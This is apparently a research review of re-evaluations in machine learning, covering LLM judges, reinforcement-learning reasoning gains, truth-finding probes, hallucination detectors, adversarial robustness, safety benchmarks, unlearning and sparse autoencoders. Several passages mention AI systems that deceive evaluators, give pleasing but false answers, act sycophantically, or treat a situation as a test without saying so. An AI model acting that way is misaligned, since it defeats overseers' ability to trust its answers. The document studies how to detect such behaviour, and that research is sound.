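A judge's preference for one system affects every question, so adding questions doesn't average it out. If such preferences have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the smallest difference that a single judge can reliably detect is 1.96 × √2 × 0.15 = 0.42 points, even with unlimited questions. Reliably detecting smaller differences requires more judges.

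Anand found detection limits of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, were below the limit for that test. The limits are probably somewhat too high for a careful study today, since Anand's nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. An improvement below the limit may be real, but a single comparison can't establish that it is.

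Asking which of two responses is better nearly eliminated the differences between judges. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, which exceeds the median published improvement in win rate of about 7 points. Researchers therefore need to show each pair in both orders.

### Retesting reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how much scores changed when the model stayed the same. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, moved scores by up to 15 points. Models also did worse without the prompt format they had learned in training.

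One model's average score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Some of that gap may be due to chance rather than hardware. With ten runs per cluster, the highest and lowest averages from five identical set-ups would differ by about 4 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one protocol, with settings suited to each model. The table shows several that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The AIME scores are averages of ten runs, and the scores on MATH-500, which has 500 questions, are averages of three.

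| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The retest found no significant improvement from the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests. That seems to understate FastCuRL's result slightly, since its gain on AIME 2025 was 2.3 times the standard error between runs. They also noted that the gains on AIME 2024 lay within the range of the starting model's individual runs. This test is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

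Reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models that had not already been trained on reasoning. Three methods raised the MATH-500 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. On AIME 2025, however, the model scored 8.7% before this training and between 7.8% and 10.7% after it.

Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9% on MATH-500, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning alone might be enough. But that version had also been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the most consistent gains in models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger models. Much of that reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning contributed to these gains too.

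### Gains from random rewards

A null baseline is a deliberately uninformative comparison that a meaningful result should beat. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) created one by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and deciding the reward for each answer by the equivalent of a coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a particular wrong solution.

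The same rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and often made them worse. Many papers had tested their methods only on Qwen models, so their gains may be due more to Qwen than to the method.

One reason is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it used Python in up to 95.6% of answers. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered that model's score by 21.6 points.

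Training on random rewards can make a model use more Python, even though the advantage is zero on average and unclipped updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability rises above the upper limit, updates that would raise it further stop counting, but updates that lower it still count, so it falls back. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls it back down. Behaviors that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

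When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer helped on average, though a few runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not.

Memorization may also have contributed. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the incorrect, random and other substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while rewarding correct answers did clearly better. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from such rewards to test questions in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that retrieve memorized answers. It treats questions that the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes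 part of what it tries to explain.

### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported scores for the starting models well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the starting model's score when properly evaluated.

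Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. The table shows the gains recalculated with the higher score as the baseline.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
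| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two evaluations. A commenter discussing the post objected that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model would be better, but said the researchers had not, as far as they knew, released the trained weights.

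Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained model. It scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, 63.2% with a prompt from another project, and 68.8% with a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. When they trained and tested the model with each prompt, the runs with the first two ended at similar scores, so the better prompt mostly raised the starting point. Much of the reported gain was therefore available without training, although rewarding correct answers still added a substantial amount.

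*Mirage or Method?*, a 2026 ICLR paper, examines when such surprising results hold and links them to how well the model already suits the task.

### Which parts of GRPO matter

If random rewards can work because of clipping, is clipping needed when the rewards are correct? Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five English mathematics tests. (The starting score for Llama is recalculated from the individual tests, because the published average does not match them.)

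| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| No clipping or probability ratios | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| No negative advantages | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| Raw rewards, no group comparison | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

Removing clipping did not visibly lower scores on these tests. Carrino and colleagues suggest that the simpler method may be stronger, but its lead is at most one point and the tables have no error bars. One of the five tests has only 40 questions, so two more correct answers on it would raise the average by one point. On two Chinese tests, the simpler method led with both Qwen models but trailed by 3.5 points with Llama.

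They also call negative feedback essential, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest Qwen model, which ended below its starting score without that feedback. The other two models lost only 1.6 and 0.3 points. The comparison within each group has better support, since removing it along with clipping lowered the average for all three models.

Clipping has no effect if the training program makes only one update from each batch of answers, because ρ is then always 1.

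### What reinforcement learning has improved

Correct rewards produced the most dependable gains. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards worked in model families where random rewards failed. With correct rewards, unlike random ones, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python more at first, then less as it became better at solving problems in ordinary language, which suggests that it was learning more than a preferred format.

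Open Reasoner Zero, another success, applied reinforcement learning to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, the model's score rose from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. The trained model beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on five of six tests.

Reinforcement learning may mostly improve reliability. Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several attempts was correct. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 points with ten. The starting model could already find most of the same solutions, but less consistently. By contrast, s1.1, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. The pattern is less clear on AIME 2025, where DeepScaleR still led by 2.2 points with ten attempts.

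Shao and colleagues likewise suspect that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, but they limit this claim to the compute used in open-source projects. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a typical run by Shao's team took about a day on eight processors. The experiments therefore can't show what larger developers gain from far longer training.

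## Safety methods tested against simpler ones: truth-finding, hallucination detection and robustness

Re-evaluations have also reduced reported gains in safety research. A standard statistical technique nearly matched a new method for finding out what a language model takes to be true. Part of the scores of false-answer detectors came from a poor measure of correctness. Stopping training early matched newer ways of making image classifiers harder to fool. Overstated gains can do more harm here than in recommender systems, because people may rely on a safety method to catch a dangerous model.

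### Looking for truth without labels

A language model may write something false even though its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, contain the right answer. It may be repeating a common misconception or giving an answer it learned that human raters prefer because it is pleasing. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. But this requires statements labeled true or false, and people can't reliably label answers to questions they can't answer themselves.

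Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that needs no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both versions, then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version. This removes the obvious difference between the two words. The probe gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

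(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction to make them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

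Another test of CCS put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. One model's accuracy when answering directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions affected the model in a similar way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that CCS found knowledge that the model's answers contradicted.

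The larger hope was that CCS could detect lies, since a method that used neither a model's answers nor human labels might still work if the model learned to deceive its evaluators. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on models that lie. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, thought the method might be a step towards recovering what superhuman systems believe, but warned that readers had been too enthusiastic about the results.

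### Most of the accuracy from a standard technique

Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question, ran PCA on the differences, and classified each question by which side of zero it fell on. This method was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 percentage points less than CCS.

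In 2023 Scott Emmons argued that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs rather than the new loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite his estimate that the simpler methods are 97–98% as effective as CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). That figure slightly overstates how close the methods are, because guessing would already be right half the time. PCA gained 2.9 percentage points over asking the models directly, compared with 4.0 for CCS.

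Some algebra explains why the results are so similar. Let u and v be the positions of a question's "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Both average zero after normalization, so the variance of their difference is

E[(u − v)²] = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv]

This is large when u and v lie far from zero and have opposite signs. Distance from zero corresponds to confidence, and opposite signs correspond to consistency, so PCA rewards roughly the same two properties as the CCS loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of problem that PCA solves. Their version has an exact solution and performs similarly to the original. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues found that a different loss produced almost the same probe at one setting, and they found tentative evidence that it produced a more accurate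 one at another.

Burns and colleagues found the PCA result encouraging because it suggested that truth is a prominent and easily found feature of the activations. But if these methods only pick out the most prominent feature, they will fail whenever something else is more prominent than truth.

### Features that have nothing to do with truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss (h − h)² = 0. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore achieves a perfect loss without containing any information about the answer.

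They also proved that any probe can be converted into a probe for an arbitrary property without changing its loss. The conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on every question where the original probe disagrees with that property. This second proof uses a corrected loss that treats the two answers symmetrically.

These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can generally detect only what the activations already represent, and in most cases they probably don't represent the number of letters. Farquhar's team therefore tested features that a model was likely to represent. In their main experiments, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and trained each type of probe from 50 random starting points.

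They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and PCA's accuracy at classifying the review's sentiment fell to chance (50%). PCA detected the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. What a CCS probe detected depended on its random initialization.

Real data rarely contain such an odd signal, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when they repeated Alice's opinion several times.

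A third experiment left out the explicit opinion. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. PCA, the simpler method, mostly predicted the right one.

A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the information the researchers wanted, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over other information. Even ordinary changes of wording affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, and the theory behind CCS gives no basis for choosing between the wordings.

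Burns had addressed this kind of objection in a 2022 essay, arguing that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list the candidates and identify the model's own knowledge among them. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and each set of beliefs would satisfy the same consistency rules. Neither side has counted such features, but the Alice experiments make it hard to assume that there are few.

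### Truth-finding since 2023

The original CCS experiments all used datasets with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later showed that unequal numbers can stop the method from working. A simple case suggests why. Suppose a direction gives +1 to every question whose answer is yes and −1 to every other question. If half the answers are yes, the variance along that direction is 1. If 90% are yes, the mean is 0.8 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so another feature can more easily have a larger variance. Balancing the dataset requires knowing the answers, and CCS was supposed to work without them.

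In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) examined why CCS did poorly on autoregressive models, which write text one word at a time, as chatbots usually do, and improved its performance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changed the normalization step to deal with distracting features. The standard step removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, but the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge either.

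Researchers still use CCS. For example, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal adapted it to test whether models represent harmful and safe statements consistently. None of this work shows that a probe trained without labels can separate a model's own knowledge from its representation of what someone else believes.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the problem has become more pressing because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading its written reasoning may therefore reveal less.

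A newer approach, which doesn't rely on consistency rules, trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is faithful, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. The descriptions may help auditors learn what a model is representing, but they aren't a general test of whether a statement is true.

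### Hallucination detectors and the length of an answer

A model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is false. Hallucination detectors give each answer a score, which should be higher for false answers. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

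To calculate this, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many papers labeled answers using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. The usual version finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and in a reference answer. If P is this sequence's share of the answer and R is its share of the reference, the score is 2PR/(P + R). An answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

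If the reference is "Shakespeare" and the model answers "The play Hamlet was written by William Shakespeare", then P is 1/8, R is 1 and the score is 0.22, so the correct answer counts as false. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words counts as false. A detector that responds only to length would therefore seem to detect false answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) tested how much this had affected published detectors. Three people checked 200 answers, including some on which ROUGE and a language model used as a judge disagreed. The judge's agreement score with the three people was 0.72, and ROUGE's was 0.14. Of the answers that ROUGE marked as false, 40% were false, compared with 74% for the judge.

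They then recalculated the detectors' scores using the judge's verdicts. The table shows the detectors' AUROC on answers from two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, averaged over three question sets. The prompts included five example answers. Perplexity here measures how improbable the answer was under the model that wrote it. Semantic entropy samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Eigenscore and effective rank are two measures of variation in the model's activations.

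| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.760 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.829 | 0.697 |
| Average answer length | – | 0.721 | – | 0.713 |
| Variation in answer length | – | 0.751 | – | 0.610 |

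For Mistral, effective rank and perplexity were the best of the four detectors under ROUGE, but under the judge semantic entropy was best and perplexity was worst. For Llama, switching from ROUGE to the judge changed the scores little, and two of them rose, so *The Illusion of Progress* overstates the result when it concludes that all methods drop steeply.

The largest fall it reports, 45.9%, is for perplexity's score for Mistral on one set of questions, without example answers in the prompt. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 31% of the original score. The published figure is higher because it divides the fall by the new score. The loss is larger still relative to chance, since the detector's margin over 0.5 shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, or by about three quarters.

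Answer length came close to the best detector for each model but did not beat it on average. The comparison slightly favors length, because a different length measure did best for each model and nobody would know in advance which to use. Still, average length beat both activation-based detectors for Mistral. Eigenscore's correlation with length was above 0.8 for both models, so it may mostly have been a more complicated measure of length.

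Length is partly a real signal, since false answers tended to be longer even when the judge decided which answers were false. Detecting hallucinations by length could easily fail on questions that need long answers, but these datasets contain few of them. The judge also counted refusals as hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues did not test detectors trained on labeled examples, so their results apply only to unsupervised detectors.

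### Robust image classifiers and early stopping

Since at least 2014, researchers have known that tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. They proposed many defenses, but stronger tests later showed that a large number of these did not work. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, held up better. Instead of training on the original images, it trains the network on the worst small change that a search can find for each image:

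minimize over the weights: Σ max L(x + δ, y)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and the maximum is over all changes δ below a fixed size.

Papers on several newer algorithms then reported better results. The best known of these algorithms was TRADES, from 2019, which was designed to balance accuracy on altered images against accuracy on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES had a robust error of 43.4%, meaning it misclassified that share of test images after the search had altered them. Researchers regarded this as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training.

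Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that much of the difference came from when training stopped. Training for longer usually does no harm in ordinary image classification, but in adversarial training the robust error on test images fell sharply when the learning rate first dropped, then rose for the rest of the run. With standard adversarial training, this error was 43.2% at its lowest and 51.4% at the end.

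The published TRADES result came from a network saved near its best point. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, almost as high as the standard method's. When they stopped the standard method early, using the same architecture and kind of test as the TRADES paper, its error was 42.3%, slightly below the published TRADES result. TRADES therefore had a large lead only when it stopped early and the standard method didn't.

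Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point on the test images, which could have made their result look better than it was. To check this, they chose it again using 1,000 separate images and a smaller network. The error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they used the test images. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all recent algorithmic gains, although their most detailed comparison was with TRADES alone.

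They also tried common remedies for overfitting, including stronger weight decay and training on blends of two images. The only one that beat early stopping alone was adding 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labeled. Combined with early stopping, this reduced the smaller network's error to 40.2%.

Researchers later made large gains in much the same way, by training bigger networks on more images, including millions produced by generative models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, made results easier to compare by testing defenses with a common set of attacks.

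### Safety scores that rise with capability

A fair comparison between two methods can still mislead if the benchmark measures something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues asked in *Safetywashing* (2024) how far common safety benchmarks measure how capable a model is. If the benchmarks mostly measure capability, a developer could train a larger model, get a higher score and present it as progress on safety.

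They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used PCA to reduce these scores to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For example, if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90%.

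The table shows some of the results. A positive correlation means that more capable models got better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
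| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the benchmarks in the first four rows are hard to distinguish from capability tests. In the last two rows, more capable models behaved worse. MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −49.9% suggests that its scores also depend on capability, although Ren and colleagues describe the correlation as low. The negative sign only means that a developer can't improve the score just by making the model more capable.

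A safety measure can also end up measuring capability because of how its score is calculated. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

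People who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their operators' goals, can object that a property may be essential for safety even if it usually improves with capability. A capable model might also pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which would make alignment a problem separate from capability. Ren and colleagues list arguments like these but consider verbal arguments unreliable. They think that if the dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

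A correlation across models also can't show why a particular method worked. If a researcher raises one model's TruthfulQA score while its capability score stays the same, the correlation in the table is no reason to dismiss the gain. Ren and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

The correlations are fairly uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for Discrim-Eval's 33.2% runs from about −6% to 64%, so the benchmark may be less independent of capability than it seems. The models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and correlations would probably be lower among leading models of similar capability, which are the ones developers most want to compare. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for future safety benchmarks, but caution that a low correlation doesn't make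 a benchmark good.

### Unlearning that may only hide knowledge

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as information useful for cyberattacks, by training it further. They usually check the result with test questions on the subject. A lower score could mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer uses it to answer.

In work connected with Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They compared individual neurons before and after unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. This agrees with earlier evidence that unlearning often leaves traces. Hiding knowledge may still prevent some casual misuse while a developer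 controls access to the model, but it gives much less protection once the developer releases the weights.

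## Sparse autoencoders against probes and random baselines

A list of the concepts a model represents would make it easier to check the model for hidden knowledge or dishonesty. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because they seemed able to provide one. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Since 2025, simpler methods have beaten SAEs at several practical tasks, and SAEs with random components have come close to fully trained ones on some standard tests. SAEs can still find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and Anthropic still uses them to study its models.

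### More concepts than neurons

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for concepts, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept, or feature, has its own direction, and an activation x is a sum of these directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + a_m f_m

Here each f is a direction and each a is the strength of that feature. At any moment, nearly all the strengths are zero.

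Two neurons can represent three features in this way if the directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the second feature is present, with strength 2. The activation is (−1, 1.73), and its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct feature strengths, (0, 2, 0). The first neuron changes with all three features, so it is hard to interpret on its own.

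If the second and third features are both present with strength 2, the activation is (−2, 0) and the dot products are −2, 1 and 1, so both features seem half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works well only if few features are present at once.

### How an SAE works, and how researchers score it

An SAE has an encoder, which finds the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

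z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. There are many more latents than entries in x, often 32 times as many. Training minimizes the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ z_j

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second encourages the SAE to use few latents. Newer designs limit the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

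Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores:

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent after reading texts that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent.
- Sparse probing tests whether a linear probe can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from only one or a few latents.
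- Causal editing tests whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

Early results were promising. In 2023 Trenton Bricken's team at Anthropic and another group found latents in small models that responded to DNA sequences and legal terms. Researchers later trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists several successful applications, such as removing bias from a classifier. In another, SAEs were better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches) when labeled data were scarce. But each of these studies examined a single example, and some used stronger baselines than others.

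### Probes in difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most when a probe has little reliable data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples than one that reads every activation value. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and made them harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, flipping up to half of the labels at random, or testing the probe on a different kind of text.

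For each task, a probe was trained on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the original activations, each with 10 hyperparameter settings.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses the available method with the best validation score, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. For wrong labels and unfamiliar text, where validation scores are a poor guide, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

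Some latents were narrower than they seemed. One that appeared to detect mentions of a living room had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of it.

An Anthropic team reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce such a result. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the baselines still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learned which tokens to focus on. Anthropic's baseline also used the whole text, but with a method that works poorly for ordinary activations. The Anthropic dataset was not available, so the weak baseline may not fully explain Anthropic's result.

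SAEs also helped the researchers find flaws in their data. One latent led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a detection dataset ended with a period more often than the human-written ones, but ordinary logistic regression led to the same discovery. Another result favored SAEs. In a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, 25% of the labels disagreed with a majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. The latent and the probe had about equal overall accuracy, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

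### Steering and detecting concepts

Researchers can also use a latent to steer a model, by adding its direction to the activations so that the model writes about the latent's concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. The concepts came from labels that language models had written for SAE latents on the website Neuronpedia. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating made the score zero.

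They also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. All the methods in the table except prompting and the standard SAE learned from up to 144 labeled examples per concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
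|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

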